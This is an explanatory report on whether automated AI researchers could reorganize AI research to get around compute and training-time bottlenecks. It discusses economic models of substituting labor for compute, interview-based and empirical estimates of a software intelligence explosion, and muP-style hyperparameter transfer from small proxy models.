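# Whether automated researchers can reorganize AI research to remove its bottleneck steps

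## The steps of AI research and what makes one a bottleneck

An automated researcher is an AI system that does research tasks, from proposing ideas to running and interpreting experiments, with little or no human help. Several companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, want to use those models as automated researchers on AI itself. They have gone some way already. AI systems now write most of the code inside such companies, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

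If this continues, research labor could become almost unlimited. But AI research also needs computing power ("compute") and time. Testing an idea usually means training a model, and training the largest models takes months. So it matters whether automated researchers could reorganize the work to depend less on these slow steps, or whether some of the steps will limit the speed of research however much labor is available.

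Much of the interest in this question comes from the idea of a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI-made software improvements accelerate AI progress while the stock of hardware stays fixed. Better AI systems supply more and better research labor, which produces still better AI systems. But if every improvement has to wait for experiments and training runs that take as long as before, those runs limit the pace of progress, however much labor is added. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, but only if no other bottleneck, such as compute or data, emerges.

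### One improvement, from idea to released model

Suppose a researcher suspects that rearranging a language model's layers would let it learn more from the same amount of computation. A language model trains by predicting the next token (roughly a word or part of one), and its loss measures how badly it predicts, so the researcher hopes for a lower loss with the same computation.

Someone has to turn the idea into code by changing the training program, fixing the bugs, and picking the hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the model's weights (the values it learns) move at each step.

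The next step is to run small tests on proxy models, which are small, cheap models that a developer trains to learn about a much larger one. Even a very good researcher can't always skip these tests by reasoning out what will work. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models, gives an example. Training on a huge archive of scientific papers sounds like a sure way to improve a model, but in practice it doesn't help and can make small models worse, probably because the papers are so specialized and narrow in style. Hugging Face's rule is never to change anything without a test showing that the change helps.

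A change that works on a tiny model may do nothing for a large one, so developers confirm it at medium size. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on the model of that name, describes how the company does this. The team trains a "ladder" of models ranging from 365 million to about 36 billion active parameters (the weights used for any one token). They fit a curve to the existing design's loss at each size, then work out how much compute that design would need to match the new design's loss. Dividing this by the compute the new design used gives the "efficiency gain". A value of 1.3 means that the old design would need 30% more compute to do as well. The team tests at several sizes because, in its experience, the benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink as the compute budget grows.

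Many current models contain layers split into "experts", only a few of which process each token. Microsoft AI compared its own design, which alternates these layers with ordinary ones, against a variant with experts in every layer, using ladder models of up to 2.6 billion active parameters. The variant was slightly better when measured by computation, with an efficiency gain of 1.03. But it scored 0.82 when measured by training time on the company's own hardware, meaning the existing design could reach the same loss in 82% of the time. The team kept the existing design. A change that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next test.

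Experimental compute is the compute used to test ideas, whatever the size of the test. It is separate from the compute for the full-scale run, the developer's largest training run, which produces the model to be released. Microsoft AI's full-scale run used about 8,000 GPUs (the chips that do the training) and 30 trillion tokens of text, followed by 3.55 trillion more in a later phase. Mistakes at this stage can waste a lot of compute. While building its SmolLM3 model, Hugging Face restarted a training run after a trillion tokens.

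Evaluation is the last step, but it also happens after every test. Microsoft AI tracks its experiments with nearly 40 internal benchmarks that measure loss on text the model has not seen, partly because these are much cheaper to run than tests that require the model to write out answers. Developers then put the model through post-training, which teaches it to reason, use tools and follow instructions. According to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, post-training can be improved more or less continuously, while the final decisions about architecture and data before a big run are a bottleneck that adding people does little to relieve.

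### What each step uses up

Researchers spend most of their own time on engineering. In the interviews for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), six of eight participants stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest that these take little dedicated time. All eight described coding and debugging as important and slow.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. It puts the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Final runs' share of the actual computation is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less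 efficiently.

The full-scale run takes up a much larger share of calendar time than of the budget. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. A step can therefore use a small part of the budget and still delay everything that depends on its result.

### Bottleneck steps and restructuring

A bottleneck step limits the pace of the whole process, so speeding up the other steps gains little. This table uses an invented cycle with round numbers to show the arithmetic.

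| Step | Days | How the time divides | What it mainly uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking and coding | 10 | spread over the cycle | researcher time |
| Small tests | 20 | ten rounds of two days | experimental compute |
| Medium-size confirmation | 20 | four rounds of five days | experimental compute |
| Full-scale run | 50 | one run | compute for the final model |
| Whole cycle | 100 | | |

If automated researchers make thinking and coding instant, the 100-day cycle still takes 90 days, a speed-up of 1.11. If they also make the small tests unnecessary, 70 days remain and the speed-up is 1.43. Even if every step before the full-scale run took no time, the run's 50 days would cap the speed-up at 2. A tenfold speed-up requires a ten-day cycle, which is impossible unless the full-scale run gets much shorter or most improvements stop needing one.

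Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a 2025 expert workshop, uses the name for one of several views of how automation might go, in which AI speeds up some research activities and the ones it can't automate hold back overall progress. In a rival view from the same workshop, faster progress soon overcomes the bottlenecks too. Participants often talked past each other because they started from different views and so disagreed about whether a given obstacle would last or soon be overcome.

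The pace of progress depends on how much each cycle achieves as well as how long it takes. If better-chosen experiments doubled the improvement from each 90-day cycle, progress would be 2.2 times as fast as before, even though the full-scale run would take just as long.

Restructuring means changing how research is done so that a bottleneck step is shortened, replaced or no longer needed. One reason to expect a lot from it is that today's methods suit a world in which skilled people are scarce. Running a crude experiment to see what happens makes sense when a researcher's week is expensive, but if labor cost almost nothing, it would make sense to spend a thousand hours first working out which experiment to run, how small it can be, and what past results already imply about the answer. Chan and colleagues list several ways around a shortage of compute: better extrapolation from small experiments,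 software that reduces the compute each experiment needs, approaches that rely less on compute, and algorithmic progress that requires no experiments. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, adds that more thinking per experiment could keep research accelerating even when experimental compute is the limiting factor.

The opposing argument is that some facts about large models can be learned only from large models. If a method's effect changes with size in ways that small tests don't reveal, somebody has to train the large model to find out, and a fixed stock of chips limits how fast that can happen. Planning can reduce the number of wasted runs, but the necessary ones still have to be done. Removing one bottleneck may also expose another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labor, experimental compute, training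 compute, the compute for running AI systems, and data as separate possible bottlenecks. Economists use a single number to describe how easily labor can replace compute, but the underlying disagreement is about how much of what a large run reveals can be learned without doing it.

### Two sets of interviews with AI researchers

For the research institute Epoch AI, Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each about their daily work and which parts of it AI might automate. He divided the core of the work into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results, with researchers moving back and forth between these steps. Writing code, debugging and monitoring training runs looked easier to automate than choosing research directions and interpreting results. Detailed planning and organizing large training jobs were somewhere in between.

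The interviews are now mainly of historical interest. Only two of the eight participants expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions within five years. Chan and colleagues report that by 2026, staff at leading AI companies were delegating core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some were delegating all their coding. The participants seem to have been right about where automation would start, but most were too cautious about how soon. Three also raised compute as a practical obstacle, because if AI agents needed a lot of it, companies might prefer to use it for experiments and larger models.

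Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews about bottlenecks with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would increase research labor 900-fold. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on separate compute.

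Most of the five researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. They nevertheless estimated that overall progress would be perhaps 2 to 20 times as fast, with a lot of uncertainty. In the invented 100-day cycle, 900 times the labor would at best cut the ten days of thinking and coding to about a quarter of an hour, and the whole cycle would still be only 1.11 times as fast. The researchers' estimates are higher because they also expected the extra labor to get more out of the available compute.

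The interviewers also asked about specific ways around the bottleneck. In the table, the overall pace is the years of normal progress each researcher considered, divided by the years they thought that progress would take with automation. The next three columns refer to the experimental part of a project, and the last refers to the whole project.

| Researcher | Overall pace | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of staff and chips |
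|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3× | 30% faster | 15% faster | 5% faster | 20% faster |
| 2 | 3.3× | 1.5–2× | less than removing bugs | more than removing bugs | about the same as removing bugs |
| 3 | 20× | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× | 10–100× |
| 4 | 2.5–10× | 2–5× | 2–5× | "massively speeds things up" | little effect |
| 5 | 3–10× | 5% faster | 10–15% faster | 15–20% faster | 5% faster |

These numbers are weak evidence for any particular speed-up. Forethought found the five researchers through its interviewers' professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The four remedies in the table were on a list the interviewers had prepared, and they read out any item a researcher hadn't already raised, so agreement on these remedies is weak evidence that they are the right ones. Other suggestions included better prompting and scaffolding (the software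 around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), many more specialized fine-tuned models, and training new models on the output of huge numbers of AI workers. The scenario also lets compute keep growing, so the estimates don't apply directly to a software-only intelligence explosion, in which compute would not grow.

The disagreement among the estimates is more informative than the averages. Estimates for running experiments at smaller scale range from 5% faster to ten times faster, and interviewees gave reasons for both. Small experiments are already standard practice, and they are limited mostly by the time it takes to write the code, which abundant AI labor would remove. But one researcher pointed out that some techniques work only at large scale. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2 at all, so a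 team that tested it only on GPT-2 could have dropped it.

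## The economic model of replacing compute with research labor

The researchers Forethought interviewed were guessing how far extra labor can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists have long studied the same problem in factories, where the inputs are workers and machinery. A standard tool is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For AI research, it reads:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

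K stands for experimental compute, L for research labor and Y for the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today, so Y = 10 means software improves ten times as fast as it does now. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters at the starting point. With a = 0.5, adding 1% to either input speeds up progress by about half a percent.

The exponent r determines how well one input can replace the other. At r = 1, the formula is a weighted sum, and enough extra labor can make up for any loss of compute. At r = 0, it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^a × L^(1−a). When r is far below zero, output depends almost entirely on the scarcer input.

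Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), instead of r. The elasticity is roughly the percentage by which a cost-minimizing company raises its ratio of compute to labor when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor. Inputs are complements if their elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

### Why fixed compute can impose a ceiling

If r is negative and compute K stays at 1, L^r shrinks toward zero as labor L grows without limit. At r = −0.4, for example, a millionfold increase in labor takes L^r from 1 to 0.004. The formula then approaches [aK^r]^(1/r), which equals a^(1/r), and no amount of labor can push the pace above that limit. For a = 0.5 and r = −0.4, the limit is 2^2.5, or about 5.7 times today's pace.

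This table gives the pace of progress, as a multiple of today's, for a = 0.5 and fixed compute.

| r | Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | 1,000,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

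Labor has diminishing returns even when there is no ceiling on progress. At r = 0, a hundred times the labor makes progress only ten times as fast. When there is a ceiling, it depends heavily on a, the weight given to compute. If that weight were two-thirds instead of a half, the ceiling at r = −0.2 would fall from 32 to less than 8.

Progress continues at the ceiling, which limits only its speed. But if good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, the same research effort will produce less and less, and adding labor will no longer compensate.

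### An elasticity from American factories

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* relies on this kind of complementarity in its case against a software-only intelligence explosion. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it used one from manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval (2014), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, had estimated that the elasticity between labor and capital in US manufacturing was about 0.7 and had been stable since 1970. They built up this figure from individual plants, counting both substitution within each plant and shifts of production between plants that use more machinery and plants that use less.

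An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to r = −0.43, and with a = 0.5 the ceiling is about five times today's pace. The published version of the study, Oberfield and Raval (2021), gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7, which lowers the ceiling to between two and five times today's pace. Taken at face value, the newer estimates strengthen the objection.

Epoch AI concluded that with an elasticity of 0.7, a software-only acceleration would die out before efficiency improved tenfold. The ceiling alone doesn't imply this. Epoch AI estimates that software efficiency currently grows three- to fourfold per year, and five times that pace would multiply it by about 240 to 1,000 in a year. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore requires a further assumption, such as that ideas rapidly become harder to find.

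Epoch AI also notes that, among the kinds of software it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, with each growing three- to fourfold a year. It adds that programming libraries, AI coding tools and laboratory equipment have automated a lot of research work without dramatically accelerating science. The growth rates suggest that experiments matter, but they don't show how well labor could replace them. Epoch AI calls the evidence low in quality and doesn't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more for AI research, though it considers a software-only explosion unlikely by default.

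### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson responded in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He understands economists' estimates of r to range from −1.2 to −0.15, and he thinks the value for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

One of his replies is that studies of the elasticity often cover situations in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could change it by many powers of ten. A twofold change reveals little about the ceiling. Under the formula, doubling labor raises the pace by 38% at r = −0.4 and by 41% at r = 0, yet the pace is limited to less than six times its starting level in the first case and has no limit in the second. This is a good reason to distrust the factory numbers, and it doesn't depend on intuitions about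 AI. But it weakens both sides, because the same data can't establish that r is close to zero either, and the formula itself may be wrong so far from anything economists have observed.

A second reply, which Davidson ranks as less important than most of the others, draws on a hypothesis by the economist Charles Jones. Estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher over longer periods, and the Cobb-Douglas function, with its elasticity of 1, describes long-run growth well. Jones's explanation is that a factory that suddenly gets many more workers can't do much with them at first because it has too few machines, but over time people invent ways of producing things that suit the new mix of inputs. Davidson argues that, similarly, a sudden supply of millions of automated researchers might speed up AI progress only a little at first, but they would then reorganize the research to use so much labor.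 He suggests that because they think fast, this could take days or weeks instead of years or decades.

This is the economic argument for restructuring, and its mechanism is plausible. *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, a later paper by Jones, shows that if the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few are far better than the rest, the economy as a whole behaves like a Cobb-Douglas function in the long run. It is unknown whether techniques for AI research follow that pattern.

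The historical evidence also comes mostly from rich economies adapting to more machinery per worker, whereas automated research would have to adapt to far more labor per chip. The claim about days or weeks is a judgment. Researchers must test new ways of doing research, and if that requires training runs, thinking faster won't shorten those runs.

Davidson gives an extreme example in which an infinite number of AI systems work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so that labor could in principle replace compute completely. He acknowledges that this isn't feasible. Automated researchers also run on chips, so this would use far more compute than it saved.

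Another reply is that factory data measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. He is right that the economic estimates leave this effect out, but the estimate of its size is based on only eight people's guesses.

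The effect of better researchers also depends on how they enter the formula. If one brilliant researcher simply counts as many ordinary ones, L rises without raising the ceiling. The ceiling rises only if better researchers learn more from each experiment, which has the same effect as adding compute. Doubling what they learn from each experiment would double the ceiling. Davidson similarly argues that as software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments on models of a given capability. How much this helps depends on whether researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which is disputed.

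Davidson also infers limits on r from the maximum speeds he finds plausible. He considers a maximum below 10 times today's speed implausible, which rules out r below about −0.3, and he has some doubts about a maximum below 30 times. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and his own thinking about how abundant labor could help, such as by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and optimizing every part of the process. He notes that washing-machine factories have no obvious equivalent of a smaller experiment.

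This reply rests almost entirely on judgment, and Forethought's earlier interviews don't support it very well. With 900 times the labor, the formula gives a pace of about 5 at r = −0.4, 10 at r = −0.2 and 30 at r = 0. Four of the five interviewees gave estimates of 10 or less. But they were asked about overall AI progress, which comes partly from growth in compute, so their estimates for software alone might have been higher.

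Finally, Davidson questions whether research is only as strong as its weakest link, as it is in the formula with a negative r, where a shortage of one input holds everything back. There may be several routes to better AI, such as extrapolating from small experiments, designing better ones, improving the software around a model, or using models to produce training data for their successors. If even one of these can go far without much compute, researchers can switch to it. Davidson calls this a "strongest link" view.

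The logic is sound, because a skeptic who defends a hard limit has to argue that it applies to every route. But Davidson has to show that at least one route goes far enough by itself, and the argument doesn't. Better software around a model, for instance, might produce quick gains that then stop until somebody trains a better model.

### What Davidson concludes

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%, even allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defines it as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Effective training compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so the growth would have to come from more efficient software.

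At Epoch AI's rate of three- to fourfold a year, that much improvement would take eight to ten years. Fitting it into one year would require an average pace eight to ten times today's. An explosion of this kind is therefore impossible if the ceiling is five or six (r = −0.4) but possible if it is 32 (r = −0.2), and the difference between those two values of r would be very hard to see in ordinary economic data.

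Davidson says the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters little while labor is between 10 and 1,000 times the human contribution. That seems to understate the difference at the upper end, where the table gives a pace of 10 for −0.2 and 32 for 0. He acknowledges that the whole exercise is very uncertain and says he isn't sure he disagrees with Epoch AI about the final answer. His range is also consistent with an explosion being unlikely.

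### Slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment instead of a formula. They ask readers to imagine a company with much less labor than today's AI companies, and then to apply the same intuition to one with much more. Their three imaginary companies all have the same total compute, equal to 10 million H100s (a type of Nvidia AI chip) running for a year.

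| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median at a leading AI company | similar to today's companies after rapid hiring | world's best |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. If losing that much labor makes a company ten times slower, he argues, gaining a similar amount should make it roughly ten times faster. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is a 20-fold speedup. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why returns to labor should drop off near the amount that human researchers happen to provide.

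One possible explanation comes from the CES formula. At r = 0, cutting labor to a hundredth makes progress ten times slower, and multiplying it by a hundred makes progress ten times faster. At r = −0.4, the same cut makes progress about 26 times slower, while the same increase makes it only 3.9 times faster. So someone who believes the elasticity is low can agree that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

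Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this possibility with a wheat field, which produces far less wheat with a hundredth of the water but little more with a hundred times the water. They doubt that AI research is at such a balance point. The compute available for research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, and neither compute nor labor has become useless. AI companies also can't hire people who think 50 times as fast, so there is no reason to expect today's speed of thought to be ideal.

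This is a strong objection to the simplest version of the model, in which the scarce input is raw compute. If the elasticity were low, companies should have spent a falling share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, and they don't seem to have done so. As a commenter on the thought experiment pointed out, the objection is weaker if the scarce input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest runs, because that number hasn't grown the way raw compute has.

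Other commenters questioned the comparison. SlowCorp has 500 million chips for its single week, or 625,000 for each researcher. One commenter argued that it would struggle mainly because existing research methods don't suit that ratio. If AI research had developed with so little labor from the start, people would have automated much more of the tuning and designed training runs to finish in a day. A SlowCorp with those methods would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much, which weakens the guess of a tenth. The same commenter thought AutomatedCorp would probably have enough working time to fix the mismatch between existing methods and its own ratio of chips to researchers, which fits Jones's hypothesis.

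Another commenter couldn't ignore the hardware differences. Ten times as many chips don't make training runs ten times as fast, so SlowCorp would do badly for reasons unrelated to labor. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to set such differences aside, but their argument relies on readers' intuitions, so it is weaker if readers can't do that.

A further objection was that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Trammell (2026) argues more generally, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, that doubling research inputs need not double progress. Greenblatt and Lifland had tried to allow for this by making SlowCorp's workforce only 5 times smaller than NormalCorp's and AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger. Greenblatt also replied that even under a harsh penalty for parallel work, having 50 times the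 workers would be worth about as much as working 5 times as fast, and AutomatedCorp's researchers work 50 times as fast anyway.

The thought experiment makes it harder to defend the assumption that human researchers happen to be near the point where more labor stops helping. It can't establish whether the true speed-up is a factor of 5 or 20, because the starting guess about SlowCorp isn't based on data.

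### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research directly. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with fewer years for the younger companies.

Their model describes how fast software quality, A, improves:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

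F is the CES formula applied to research compute and labor, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how progress changes the search for further improvements: above 1, each further percentage gain gets easier to find, and below 1 it gets harder. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for the cost of working in parallel. Whitfill and Wu define an intelligence explosion as explosive growth in A while hardware stays fixed, and they work out when it happens:

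| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − a)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When the elasticity is below 1, research effort reaches the ceiling and more AI labor eventually adds nothing. Growth can then explode only if φ exceeds 1, in which case human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible. However, their definition of an explosion is stricter than Davidson's. At r = −0.2 the elasticity is 0.83, so their model would normally rule out an explosion, but progress could still become up to 32 times as fast and might meet Davidson's definition as it accelerates.

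A commenter on an earlier version of the study argued that better software reduces the compute needed to run both experiments and AI researchers. Both inputs can therefore grow on fixed hardware, which makes an explosion possible with a much lower φ. Whitfill and Wu agreed, provided that the same improvements help with both and that the scarce input is compute itself.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. In the model, if companies respond to a fall in price by buying a lot more compute per researcher, this implies that the two are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu ran two versions of the calculation. The compute version uses total research compute. The frontier version uses the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest training runs, which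 they calculate by dividing research compute by training compute.

The compute version gave an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that labor and compute replace each other easily. The frontier version gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make labor and frontier experiments perfect complements, so adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

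An example with invented numbers shows how the definition of an experiment can reverse the answer. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while wages stay the same, the largest training run grows 100-fold, and a company starts using 100 times as much research compute per researcher. In the compute version, a tenfold fall in price goes with a 100-fold rise in use, so the elasticity is 2. In the frontier version, each experiment now needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The company still runs the same number of experiments per researcher despite the higher price, so the elasticity is 0.

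Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different data and methods:

| Check | Compute version | Frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which isn't quite right, because with different compute prices the compute version's estimate falls to 0.89, and a ceiling exists for values below 1. The estimate is only about one standard error below 1, and with a = 0.5 the ceiling would be above 300, so the practical difference may be small. Still, the compute version doesn't reliably show that the inputs are substitutes.

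A more serious weakness in the data is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data. The frontier estimate therefore depends entirely on how staff numbers moved with prices and training compute, and can't show whether companies ran fewer frontier experiments as these became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

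The ratio is also doubtful. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, which suggests that experiments used far more compute than the runs behind released models. An error in the ratio would affect the elasticity only if its size changed from year to year.

Other inputs also involve a lot of guesswork. The staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees. Reliable wage data come from financial statements that cover only DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job postings and salary websites. They also had to guess which chips each company used in each year. The model treats all labor alike, so it can't predict what smarter or faster researchers would do.

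There is some reason to prefer the frontier version. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the compute version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change its result, but it changes the result completely. Both versions could still be wrong, and the study has too few observations to settle which is closer to the truth.

The frontier version also includes a factor, x, for how much smaller than the largest runs an experiment can be and still be informative. If results from runs a thousandth of the size carry over reliably, x is 1,000, and the same compute provides 1,000 times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu hold x constant, so it has no effect on their estimate. Automated researchers that found ways to raise x would increase the scarce input, so they could speed up progress even if the elasticity were very low.

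## Tuning hyperparameters on small models and transferring them

Hyperparameter transfer lets developers choose training settings with small experiments instead of large ones. They find good settings on a proxy model, then use a fixed rule to transfer them to a much larger model.

The learning rate is usually the most important setting. A rate that is too high makes training diverge, meaning the loss shoots up and doesn't recover, while one that is too low slows learning and wastes compute. The best rate normally depends on the model's width, which is the number of values each layer passes to the next. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers of different widths and found that the best learning rate shifted about tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192. The narrowest network's best rate worked very badly in the widest one. A developer who can't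 predict this shift has to guess the rate for a large model or try several rates at full scale.

### Why the best learning rate shifts

A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The initial weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and their sum grows only with √n. Standard practice is to scale the initial weights by 1/√n, which keeps the sum about the same size at any width.

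The changes that training makes to the weights don't cancel in this way. Adam, a common algorithm for updating weights, changes each one by roughly the learning rate at each step, in whichever direction lowers the loss. These changes tend to line up with the inputs, so the unit's output changes by about n times the learning rate. With inputs of size 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, one step changes the output by about 0.26 at width 256 and by 4.1 at width 4,096. So a learning rate that is reasonable for the narrow network is far too large for the wide one.

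Lowering the learning rate everywhere would fix the hidden layers but harm the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. Widening the model doesn't make an embedding add up more terms, so a lower rate only slows its learning, and in a very wide model the embeddings would hardly learn at all.

The maximal update parameterization, or muP, solves this by giving each type of layer its own rule. A parameterization is a set of rules for adjusting initial weights and learning rates to the model's size. This table applies muP's rules for Adam to a transfer from width 256 to width 4,096, a factor of 16. The starting rate of 0.008 is invented.

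| Weights | Rule for the learning rate | Rate at width 256 | Rate at width 4,096 | Typical size of initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (embeddings) | constant | 0.008 | 0.008 | unchanged |
| Hidden | proportional to 1/width | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 1/4 as large |
| Output | proportional to 1/width | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 1/16 as large |

In the earlier example, a hidden-layer learning rate of 0.001 at width 256 would become 0.0000625 at width 4,096, and one training step would again change the output by about 0.26.

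With these rules, a network's behavior during training approaches a fixed limit as its width grows. Two wide enough networks therefore behave alike and have nearly the same best base learning rate. The standard parameterization has no such limit, because the network's output after a single training step grows without bound as width increases.

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) gave the first proof that transfer works, though only for networks without the nonlinear functions that real networks apply between layers. As the width grows, the best learning rate approaches a nonzero constant under muP and zero under the standard parameterization. Hayou notes that other researchers have had mixed results with muP on large language models, so the proof doesn't settle how well muP works in practice.

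### From 40 million to 6.7 billion parameters

The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* used a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Yang and colleagues shrank the width to 256 to make a proxy with about 40 million parameters, and tried random combinations of settings on it. The search used about 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. With the transferred settings, the large model reached a loss of 1.98 on text it had not seen, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with OpenAI's settings. The large model with transferred settings performed about as well as a GPT-3 model twice its size.

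Yang and colleagues disclose two flaws in this comparison. The rerun used a different form of attention by mistake, and the muP model ran at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging at the usual precision. These differences may explain some of the improvement. Their test on BERT, an earlier language model, shows more clearly that the rules matter. Transferring settings from a 13-million-parameter proxy to a 350-million-parameter model made training diverge under the standard parameterization, while under muP the large model beat the published baseline.

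As the target model grows, the proxy can stay the same size, so the search takes up a shrinking share of the budget. This works because the best settings stop changing at a small width, such as 256, while the loss keeps improving well beyond it. Yang and colleagues call this difference a theoretical puzzle. Because of it, a proxy that finds the right learning rate may still be a poor guide to the large model's performance, which developers have to forecast separately with scaling laws.

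Researchers still use the 2022 rule in much the same form. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026), which proposes a new language-model architecture, multiplies the base learning rate for hidden layers by 64/width. The best base rate for its smallest model, with half a million parameters, was also best at the larger widths tested.

### Depth, batch size and training length

Developers also scale models by adding layers, training on more tokens and using larger batches (a batch is the text a model processes between weight updates). The original muP theory covers only width, but Yang and colleagues found in experiments that settings often carried over across these other changes too. One exception was the best size for the initial weights, which changed with depth.

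In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each block of layers adds its output to a running total, so a deeper model makes more additions. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CompleteP, which makes each block's contribution smaller as the number of blocks grows. This lets a learning rate tuned on a shallow model work on a deeper one. It also prevents "lazy" learning, in which layers stay close to a linear approximation of their starting state and the model benefits less from its depth. CompleteP improved compute efficiency by 12–34% over the best earlier method.

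At Apple, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, corrected some of CompleteP's rules and added others for batch size and training length. They call the result Complete(d)P. Their added rule for the learning rate comes down to one formula:

(learning rate)² × number of steps = constant

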